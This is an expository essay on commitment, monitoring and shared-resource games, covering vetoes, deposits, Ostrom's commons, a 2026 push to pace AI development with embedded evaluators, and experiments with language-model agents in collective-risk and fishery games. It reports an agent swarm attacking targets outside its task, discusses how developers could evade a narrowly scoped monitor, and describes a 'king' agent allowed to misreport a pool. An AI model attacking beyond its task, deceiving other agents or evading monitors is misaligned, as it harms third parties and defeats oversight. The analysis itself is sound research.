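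A veto that expires only delays an action. Suppose any of the five judges can postpone an action for a year, after which a majority decides, and that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. Even if the judges learn nothing during the delay, the group keeps 88% of the possible gain from good actions, compared with 33% if vetoes are permanent. It still passes 0.86% of harmful actions, so the delay adds protection only if someone uses the time to look for evidence. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. If a veto lapsed without a vote and anyone could then act, the unilateralist's curse would return.

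Groups can also set different thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions. If the loss from undoing a harmful action is half the gain from a good one, the five judges need only two approvals. If the harm is permanent and 100 times as large as the gain, they need four. But someone has to decide which threshold applies, and a party that wants to act has a reason to call its action reversible. The group could apply the stricter threshold unless four judges agree that the action can be undone.

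Refusing to act can be irreversible too. Suppose the judges must decide whether to open a dam's floodgates before a storm. Opening them unnecessarily would ruin farmland worth 100, and leaving them closed when the storm is severe would destroy a town worth 100. Both mistakes are permanent, but the losses are equal, so a majority is still the best rule. If the town were worth 10,000, any one judge should be able to open the gates.

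## Restraints that make promises credible

A group can decide by vote what it will do, but a member may still break its promise to go along after the others have acted on it. If the others foresee this, they will not rely on the promise, and the member loses whatever it could have gained by being trusted. A commitment device is anything that makes a party keep its word, either by removing the option of breaking it or by making the party worse off for breaking it.

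### Why a party might want a limit on itself

Schelling asks how a kidnapper who has lost his nerve could safely release his captive. The captive promises not to go to the police, but once he is free he has no reason to keep that promise. Schelling suggests that the captive confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could later expose him. The captive gains by giving the kidnapper this power over him, because it makes his promise credible. Similarly, Schelling argues that a company no one could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would have only its promise to repay.

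Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier must build a factory that is useful to only one customer. The customer could later cancel and leave the supplier with a worthless factory, so the supplier charges more or refuses to build. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a hostage, something it will lose if it cancels. Williamson argues that the best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and very little to the holder, because a holder who valued it might provoke a breach to keep it. If both sides could break the agreement, they can exchange hostages.

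Rulers also have difficulty making their promises credible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that English kings borrowed on bad terms because they could refuse to repay. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and many members belonged to the classes that lent the money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, though the war with France also gave the government more reason to borrow. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates remained high and volatile for four decades. Lenders may have needed that long to trust the new limits.

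Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem* (2008) starts with a leader who is still fighting for power. He needs supporters but can reward them only after he wins, when he no longer needs any particular one of them. If they cannot communicate, he can cheat them one at a time. He will therefore attract more support if he creates a council where they meet, because mistreating one supporter would then become common knowledge and turn all of them against him.

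| Who accepts the limit | What they give up | What they gain | What the limit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | Secrecy about a crime | Release | The kidnapper can expose the crime later |
| Customer | A hostage | A factory built for its needs | The holder would not profit from keeping the hostage |
| King | Power to tax or default alone | Larger loans | Parliament has its own reasons to protect lenders, and the king cannot ignore it |
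| Leader | Safety from his own supporters | Their help in winning | Supporters hear of one another's treatment and react together |

In each case, one party wants another to take a risk now in return for good conduct later. Without the limit, the first party would gain by breaking its promise. The other party must be able to see the limit before taking the risk, and the party that accepted the limit must be unable to remove it afterwards. A promise to create a council next year would not help the leader, because the other side would have to take the risk before the council existed.

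A limit that holds a party to its promise can also stop it from responding to another party's breach, as switching costs did in Lipman and Wang's second game.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose two rival firms agree to slow down a risky project. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without a commitment device, both rush.

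Now each firm leaves a deposit of *h* with an outsider and forfeits it if a monitor reports a breach. The monitor detects 80% of breaches but wrongly reports 10% of firms that kept their promise.

If the other firm slows down, a firm expects 3 − 0.1*h* from slowing down too and 5 − 0.8*h* from rushing, where *h* is the deposit. Slowing down is better if 0.7*h* > 2, so *h* must exceed about 2.86. If the other firm rushes, a firm expects −0.1*h* from slowing down and 1 − 0.8*h* from rushing, so a deposit above about 1.43 is enough. With a deposit above about 2.86, each firm therefore does better to slow down whatever the other does.

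More generally, if the monitor detects a share *d* of breaches and wrongly reports a share *f* of honest firms, the deposit *h* must exceed 2/(*d* − *f*). An honest firm loses *f* × *h* on average. The table shows the results for the smallest deposit that works.

| Breaches detected | Honest firms wrongly reported | Deposit must exceed | Average loss to an honest firm | What each firm gets if both slow down |
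|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 10% | 2.86 | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 60% | 10% | 4.00 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 20% | 6.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 20% | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 20% | 20.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |

In the fifth row, the firms do no better than they would without an agreement, even though neither ever breaks it. In this game, the agreement is worth joining only if a firm that cheats is more than twice as likely to be reported as one that does not.

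Improving the evidence usually costs less than raising the penalty. If the firms forfeit their deposits only when two independent inspections both report a breach, the chance of detecting a breach falls to 64%, but the chance of a false finding falls to 1%. The required deposit rises only from 2.86 to 3.17, and the average loss to an honest firm falls from 0.29 to 0.03. Two inspectors who rely on the same faulty instrument would give much less protection.

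It also matters who gets the forfeited money, as in Williamson's point about hostages. The other firm would have a reason to make false accusations if it received the money, and a monitor who received it would have a reason to find breaches that did not happen.

A deposit deters a breach but does not undo the damage. If rushing could cause permanent harm to outsiders, the agreement has to rely entirely on deterrence, which is limited because no firm can forfeit more than it owns. A firm that expects a breach to make it immune from courts and rivals would not count the deposit as a cost.

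### Watching and punishing in the field

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares groups that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations with groups that had failed to do so. In many of the lasting cases, the rules let people monitor each other with almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns at a canal, the next in line arrives early and would notice if the current user ran over time, and the current user would notice if the next one started early. In the Turkish fishery at Alanya, fishers drew lots for sites and moved along by one site each day, so an intruder at a good site would meet the person whose turn it was.

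Some groups paid for monitoring. In the Swiss village of Törbel, people could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the fine. This gave him a motive to look for violations and, in principle, to invent them, but anyone in the village could check his claims by counting the cows.

Penalties for a first offence were often surprisingly small and rose with repeat offences, a pattern Ostrom calls graduated sanctions. An offender who gets a small fine learns that others have noticed, and everyone else sees that the rules are working. A large fine could turn a farmer who had a single bad year against the whole arrangement. A light first penalty also protects honest people, who are sometimes wrongly found to have broken the rules.

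Suppose the two firms adopt this approach, so that a first finding brings a warning and a firm loses its deposit only if the monitor reports it again the next season. A firm that rushes once and then behaves will lose its deposit 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a firm that never rushes. Deterring that single breach would take a deposit of more than about 28.6, ten times as much as before. Ostrom's groups could be lenient because one extra cow does not destroy a pasture. Where a single breach can cause permanent damage, a group needs to prevent the first one, for example with a ledger that blocks excessive draws.

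Ostrom also found that in lasting groups the monitors were users or accountable to them. She chose cases she could learn from, so they do not show how often such rules succeed. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found broad support for her principles.

### Promises that bind only if everyone accepts

If only one of the two firms leaves a deposit of 3, it will slow down while its rival rushes. Its expected payoff is then −0.3. Without the deposit, it would have rushed too and received 1. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional, one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

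Each firm can avoid this risk with a conditional promise to slow down if the other does. But if each promise depends on the other, someone has to establish that both conditions hold. Promise Theory, a framework for describing cooperation among people and machines, makes this a general requirement. According to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026), a conditional statement becomes a promise only when the agent also passes on information about the condition.

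Zhu and colleagues handle this with a Markov commitment game, which has the following stages.

1. Every party sees the current situation and announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Every party sees all the proposals and either accepts or rejects the whole set.
3. If all accept, each must carry out its proposal. If anyone rejects, all are free to do what they like.
4. The parties receive their payoffs, the situation changes, and they start again.

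Suppose both firms propose to slow down. If both accept the plan, each gets 3. If either rejects it, both are released from it and rush, so each gets 1. If one firm instead proposes to rush while the other proposes to slow down, the plan would, if accepted, give the first firm 5 and the second 0, so the second rejects it and both again get 1. Neither firm can do better than to propose slowing down and accept, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as Zhu and colleagues prove.

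In equilibrium, both firms could also reject every plan, because accepting alone has no effect. But a firm that likes the joint plan risks nothing by accepting, since its acceptance binds it only if the other firm also accepts. This removes the fear of going first, which kept Rubinstein's players and the two generals from acting.

Zhu and colleagues also trained software agents to play such games. The agents learned to consider how their proposals would affect the others' decisions to accept. They earned more than agents that learned independently, used payment contracts, or used a mediator. In these games, however, every agent sees the whole situation, and the environment enforces any plan that all have accepted. Real parties have to set up monitoring and enforcement themselves. The acceptance stage also gives every party a veto, which becomes a greater obstacle as the group grows.

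### Slowing AI development together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to accelerate work on the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training. The essay links its goal to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A public letter can put its signatories' reputations at stake, but it does not by itself give anyone a way to check what they do.

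Under the plan, each developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting evaluators in. Under the basic rule of Promise Theory, an agent can make promises only about itself, so Amodei could not promise what OpenAI or China would do. Letting evaluators in also gives rivals no lead, whereas slowing down alone might. But evaluators fill only the monitor's role in the example of the two firms. They make breaches easier to detect, and someone still has to define a breach and set the penalty. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay sets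 no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each developer should slow down.

#### Monitors inside the companies

In the past, evaluators mainly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also publish reports on their own risks, but Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

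On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving evaluators employee-like access and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). The two companies then carried out their pledges differently.

Starting in October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly. METR cannot see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model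 design because evaluators may also work for other companies.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. They can question only employees OpenAI approves, although they can suggest others. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

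Apollo also faces tighter limits on publication. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, explain publicly what it could not examine, and UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that Amodei had described as part of an evaluator's role.

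The deposit example shows why the scope of an assessment matters. Suppose the monitor checks only half of a firm's work. If the firm does not know which half, detection falls from 80% to 40% and false findings from 10% to 5%, and a deposit of about 5.7 is still enough to deter cheating. If the firm knows, it can break the agreement in the unchecked half, and no deposit will deter it. A company that has negotiated the scope of its evaluation is closer to the second case.

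Inspectors' capacity is a further limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, but the small number of inspectors supports his argument, because they cannot find problems in files they don't have time to read.

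A company can capture even an honest monitor. The monitors Ostrom studied answered to the people who would suffer from a breach. AI evaluators depend for access on the companies they examine, and a company can decline to renew a pilot. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether a company will invite it back.

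#### What an evaluation found

An earlier METR review of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this kind of access. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration overall.

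Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. So the evidence that would reassure a rival about Anthropic's pace could also help the rival speed up.

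The finding fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down but still not slow down alone. It does not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because much of the acceleration happened before Amodei's essay. A later measurement would be better evidence.

#### What binds the parties

The White House took up part of the plan on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary self-policing. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. None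 of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The table shows where this left the main parties going into December 2026.

| Party | What it cannot see for itself | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How fast its rivals are moving internally | Its own pledge, and METR's right to publish |
| OpenAI | The same | Its own pledge, and agreements with four assessors |
| US government | What companies do not disclose | No duty under the accord to limit the pace of AI |
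| US and China, towards each other | What the other country's developers are doing | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

A hotline can keep two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't show either government how fast the other is moving, and it doesn't limit what either can do.

Some outside penalties exist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A company can also lose customers, investors or staff. These penalties resemble a deposit, except that nobody knows the amount in advance and they punish visible harm more reliably than a broken promise to slow down.

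By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace overall. A law could bind companies that would never volunteer, and it could set a penalty, but it would still depend on monitoring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of the risk reports but doubts that a law could specify reports that are hard for a determined company to game.

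Without a deposit or a law, the main penalty for a breach is that the others stop slowing down too. With the payoffs used earlier, a firm that secretly rushes gains 2 a month until its rival notices, then loses 2 a month compared with continued cooperation. Ignoring discounting, cheating yields a net gain if it goes unnoticed for more than half of the agreed period. In a one-year slowdown, a monitor who reports within six months can deter cheating. But if a three-month lead would let one firm stay ahead permanently, a report after six months would come too late. Faster AI progress therefore makes a slowdown more urgent and harder to enforce.

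#### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that others will not slow down. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China. The disagreement is largely about how much of a lead developers can give up. Suppose a group of developers is 12 months ahead of an outsider. If the group drops to half its speed and the outsider moves at the group's old speed, the outsider catches up after 24 months. The group has more time if the outsider mainly copies its methods, and less if the lead is smaller than it looks. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that other tools can restrain China.

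Delay can also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. As with the dam, waiting is worthwhile only if the parties learn something that could change what they do. Amodei says a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks researchers would learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers can learn about the dangers only by studying capable models, this argument supports slowing down more than stopping completely.

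Critics have also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers and of seeking rules that would suit it. A limit can favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. This is a reason not to let the leading companies write the limits themselves, but it does not show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

### Unequal limits and races to commit

The same rule can restrain some parties more than others. If one of the two firms in the earlier example would get 9 instead of 5 by rushing alone, it will keep its promise when the other slows down only if its deposit is at least 6/0.7, or about 8.6. If both leave a deposit of 3, only the other firm has enough reason to slow down. The tempted firm rushes and expects 9 − 0.8 × 3 = 6.6, while the other expects −0.3 and would have been better off with no agreement. The deposits would have to reflect what each firm could gain from a breach, but the firms know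 this best and have a reason to understate it.

Commitment can also make matters worse when the parties want to commit to different things. Ada and Ben, for example, each gained by drawing first from their shared reservoir. Suppose each can lock a pump so that it draws a fixed amount and can't be reset. Both then have a reason to lock their pumps early. If Ada locks hers at 8 units and Ben locks his at 6 before either learns of the other's choice, they draw 4 units more than the safe limit of 10 and ruin the reservoir. Developers could end up in the same position if each took on debts that only rapid progress could repay, hoping that its rivals would slow down instead.

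The acceptance stage of the Markov commitment game removes the advantage of acting quickly, because no proposal binds anyone until all the parties have seen the whole set. Ada and Ben could use such a stage by agreeing to a lock that keeps both pumps off until they have both approved the two settings. They would have to install the lock before either could set a pump alone.

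## Experiments with resources that can collapse

Researchers use games to test restraint because they can't destroy real resources to find out which safeguards would have saved them. In these games, a group that takes too much, or pays too little, can lose everything. In some, players pay to prevent a disaster. In others, they draw on a stock that grows back only if they leave enough of it.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

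Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to study decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a known probability. Players never get their contributions back. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

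Suppose five players pay their shares. If the sixth pays hers, she keeps 20 units. If she pays nothing, the fund falls short and she keeps her 40 units only if the disaster does not happen. Paying nothing is worth 4 units on average at a 90% risk, so she should pay, but 36 units at a 10% risk, so she should not. The two choices are worth the same at a 50% risk. When the risk is higher than that, equal payments are an equilibrium, but so is everyone paying nothing, because one player's 40 units cannot reach the target alone. When the risk is lower, the group does better to keep its money and accept the risk.

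Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, report that Milinski's groups reached the target in half their games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk. People evidently responded to the stakes, but half the groups still failed at 90%, even though players would have kept 20 units on average by succeeding and could expect no more than 4 if they failed.

### A target nobody can locate

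Players in this game know the exact target. Suppose instead that the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 140, and that the risk is still 90%. The group can be certain of reaching it by paying 140, or 23⅓ each, which leaves every player with 16⅔. But a player who pays 2 units less raises the chance of falling short only from 0 to 5%. Her expected loss is 5% × 90% × 18⅔ = 0.84, which is less than the 2 units she saves. The other players have the same incentive, and the cuts stop only when each player pays about 19.4. The fund then holds about 116 units and falls short 60% of the time, and each player expects to keep about 9.6.

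With a known target of 120, the same cut of 2 units would make failure certain and she would lose 90% × 22 = 19.8, so every contribution is decisive. When the target is uncertain, each player can save a little by contributing less, at a small risk. In this example, the group can hold to the safe total only if the range of possible targets is narrower than about 17 units.

Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect. If the risk is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, the average is still 90%, and a player who cares about averages has the same reason to pay. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported laboratory results in which cooperation held up when players were unsure how much damage a disaster would do, but collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. A group that wants to stay on the safe side of a limit can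 therefore benefit more from learning where the limit is than from a better estimate of the damage.

Cooperation is also harder when members face different risks. Suppose three of the six players face a 90% risk and three a 10% risk, with a known target of 120. Avoiding the disaster is worth up to 36 units to each high-risk player but only 4 to each low-risk player. Across all six players, that adds up to exactly 120, so the group can succeed only if the high-risk players pay nine times as much as the others. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) simulated 200 simple learning agents that met in groups of six and chose whether to pay a tenth of their wealth. When risks were uneven, high-risk agents paid more, but not enough to make up for the lower payments of low-risk agents.

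### Language models in the same game

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five language models. In the basic test, six copies of one model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%. The copies could not communicate with each other.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Average expected savings |
|---|---|---|---|
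| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Over these risk levels, the best possible play leaves an average of 25.5 units per player, and contributing nothing leaves 20.0. Only the Gemini model did as well as a group that contributes nothing. Success rates don't show this, since Grok's groups always reached the target but kept contributing long after the fund was full. Qwen's groups contributed steadily for nine rounds, and then almost every copy contributed nothing in the last.

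The rules are the same as Milinski's, so the success rates of people and models can be compared, although the models had no real money at stake. At a 10% risk, groups of people never reached the target, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok groups almost always did. This doesn't make the models better cooperators, because at that risk reaching the target cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

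Four of the five models made payments even at zero risk, when paying helps nobody. A very cautious player might want protection against a low risk, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk.

To see how the models respond to others, Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted players. They found its best reply by checking all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten payments. The best reply is to pay nothing if the partners never pay, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always pay 4, because they reach it without the model. If they always pay 2, the best reply is to pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and a total of exactly 20 when it is above 50%. The models played a best reply in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the equal share they tended to pay anyway.

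A model that hasn't been told its partners follow a script might reasonably pay at first to encourage them, but this reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. When its partners never paid, Qwen put in an average of 12.1 units after the target had become unreachable. When its partners always paid 4, Grok put in 16.2 units after the fund was full. The other three models almost completely stopped paying once the outcome was settled. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this waste may come from addition errors.

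"Without adaptation" in the title therefore applies mainly to the size of the risk, because the models adjusted to their partners, though often imperfectly, but hardly at all to the risk. When partners paid fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for four of the models. The level of risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, compared with half for a player who always made the best reply.

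Three of the models went on paying about the same amount at low and high risk, even though they mostly answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked them, in separate calls, which of two plans had the higher average payoff at each risk. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered had a larger effect. At zero risk, the Claude model's payment fell from 18.0 to 0.3 and the Gemini model's from 19.9 to 1.4. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly different amounts at low and high risk, with 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

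#### One missing payment

A group that aims for exactly 120 units has no margin for error, so any member can make it fail in the last round. Groups of six Gemini copies never missed the target, but when a Qwen copy replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude and Grok groups contributed more than the target required, so they could still reach it with a Qwen copy in the group. Like the water that the three farms left in the reservoir, the extra units are wasted if every member is reliable but protect the group if one isn't.

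Competition between models can make this worse. Within any one game, the player that contributes least ends up with the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to simulate users who switch to models that earn more. When the whole population was a single group of six, switching favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when users picked models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the Gemini model won at moderate and high risk. Removing one of the available models could change the winner.

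### A lake that can run dry

The second family of games adds a resource that recovers if the players don't overuse it. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. For up to 12 months, they alternate between using the resource and discussing it. The game ends early if the resource collapses.

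In a typical lake, five agents fish a stock of 100 units. After each season the remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 units. If each agent takes 10 units, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next season. The table shows what happens if each tries to take 12.

| Season | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | Fish next season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
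| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent takes two extra units each season, a supply that could have lasted permanently collapses in three seasons. After the first season, the agents can still repair the damage by taking only 6 each for one season. After the third, nothing is left to double, so the supply cannot recover.

Borah (2026) writes in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that only a small fraction of models in the 2024 results kept the resource going, and that the others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Those models are now old, and researchers have since mostly studied how the outcome depends on the arrangements around the agents.

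One such arrangement is how the prompt describes the other agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they regarded one another, or how much they trusted or influenced one another, and kept the rules of the lake the same. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B in groups of three or five, with five runs per condition. In groups of three, sustainability scores were clearly higher with entirely positive relations than with entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with saying nothing about relations, positive descriptions helped some models and harmed others. Even stating that all relations were neutral changed the results. Two GovSim studies may therefore get different results because of a few words in the prompt.

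### Agents that write their own laws

In most of these games the researcher sets the rules, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) the agents do. Five agents discuss the state of the lake and write laws as short computer programs, which can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings or remove a member. A program tests each law on a copy of the lake and shows the voters what the law would do. A law that wins a majority applies automatically in every later round.

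Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. A full lake holds 100 units and can supply 50 per round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it holds 56 units and can supply 28 per round, enough for four agents. Rehm ran every condition five times with each of eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Agents the group had voted out did not count as starved.

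| Lake | Who makes the rules | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 100 | No laws | 21 |
| Holds 100 | Majority vote | 30 |
| Shrinks to 56 | No laws | 0 |
| Shrinks to 56 | Majority vote | 1 |
| Shrinks to 56 | One agent alone | 6 |
| Shrinks to 56 | Majority vote, with more reasoning before each decision | 11 |
| Shrinks to 56 | Majority vote, with 100 units in a common treasury | 11 |

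Self-made laws appear to help when there is enough for everyone, but the evidence is weak. After correction for the six comparisons Rehm made, a gain like this would arise by chance about one time in five. In an intermediate lake, where supply over the whole game exactly matched demand, 2 of 40 runs succeeded with laws and 2 succeeded without them.

Longer reasoning and a treasury each raised the number of successful groups to 11. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed members. Of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury, ten kept all five members and voted to share out the reserve. Because of this reserve, which Rehm supplied at the start of the game, these ten groups did not have to choose whom to remove.

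#### Removals that fail at the vote

Without those aids, the agents often drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them. Of the 2,171 proposals they made across the three lakes, 16.9% were laws whose preview named a member for removal, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Catch caps made up 46.6% of the proposals, and 35.4% of the caps passed.

Rehm's claim that voting was the main obstacle to success at the harshest lake is only partly convincing. Of the 118 laws there that named members for removal, 91 would have removed at least two at once, although a lake that supplies 28 units can feed four. Voters had good reason to reject many of these. Agents who faced removal voted yes 6% of the time, but those the law would have spared did so only 18% of the time. When one agent could pass laws alone, every removal went through, yet only 6 of 40 groups succeeded. That agent also passed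 fewer laws overall than a majority did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting one agent decide.

To test the vote itself, Rehm took one law from a recorded run and changed when its removal clause would take effect. When the clause applied immediately and the preview named the member to be removed, 8.3% of voters approved the law. When it applied in a later round and the preview named nobody, 54.7% approved. Most voters who saw the deferred version described the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

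This resembles the river treaty that countries can sign only before they know who will gain. Agents approved their own deferred removal as readily as another's when the ballot did not say who would go, but far less readily when it did. Delay explained more of the effect than not knowing who would lose, since an immediate removal that gave the number of members but no names still won only 15.0% approval. Delay can help a group reach agreement, but it can also lead the group to accept a harsh rule that it would refuse to carry out immediately.

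A sentence in the prompt could affect agents' behavior as much as any rule. Under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm concludes that the models have almost no stable disposition towards self-sacrifice, at least in this setting.

### One agent with power over the pool

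In Borah's experiment, the agents are no longer equal. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is permanently lost. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent receives a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and none can take more than $30. A "boss" has the same cap but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king alone sees the size of the pool and can lie about it to the others.

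Even a selfish king should hold back until the last round, the only one in which taking everything is profitable. If each of the four takes $15, the pool refills and everyone earns 20 per round, or 240 over the game. A king who seizes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 and then nothing.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs per condition. The table shows total results across six of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

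| Arrangement | Runs out of 30 in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 |
| Boss who moves last | 14 |
| King who moves last without a cap | 7 |
| King who can also misreport the pool | 4 |

Across all eleven models, average survival fell by 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3% in the three unequal versions. The boss and the king differ only in the cap, so the drop from 14 to 7 is a fairly clean measure of the effect of capping the strongest member. The drop from 27 to 14 is larger, even though the boss can take no more than anyone else. Moving last and seeing the other agents' choices was enough to cause it.

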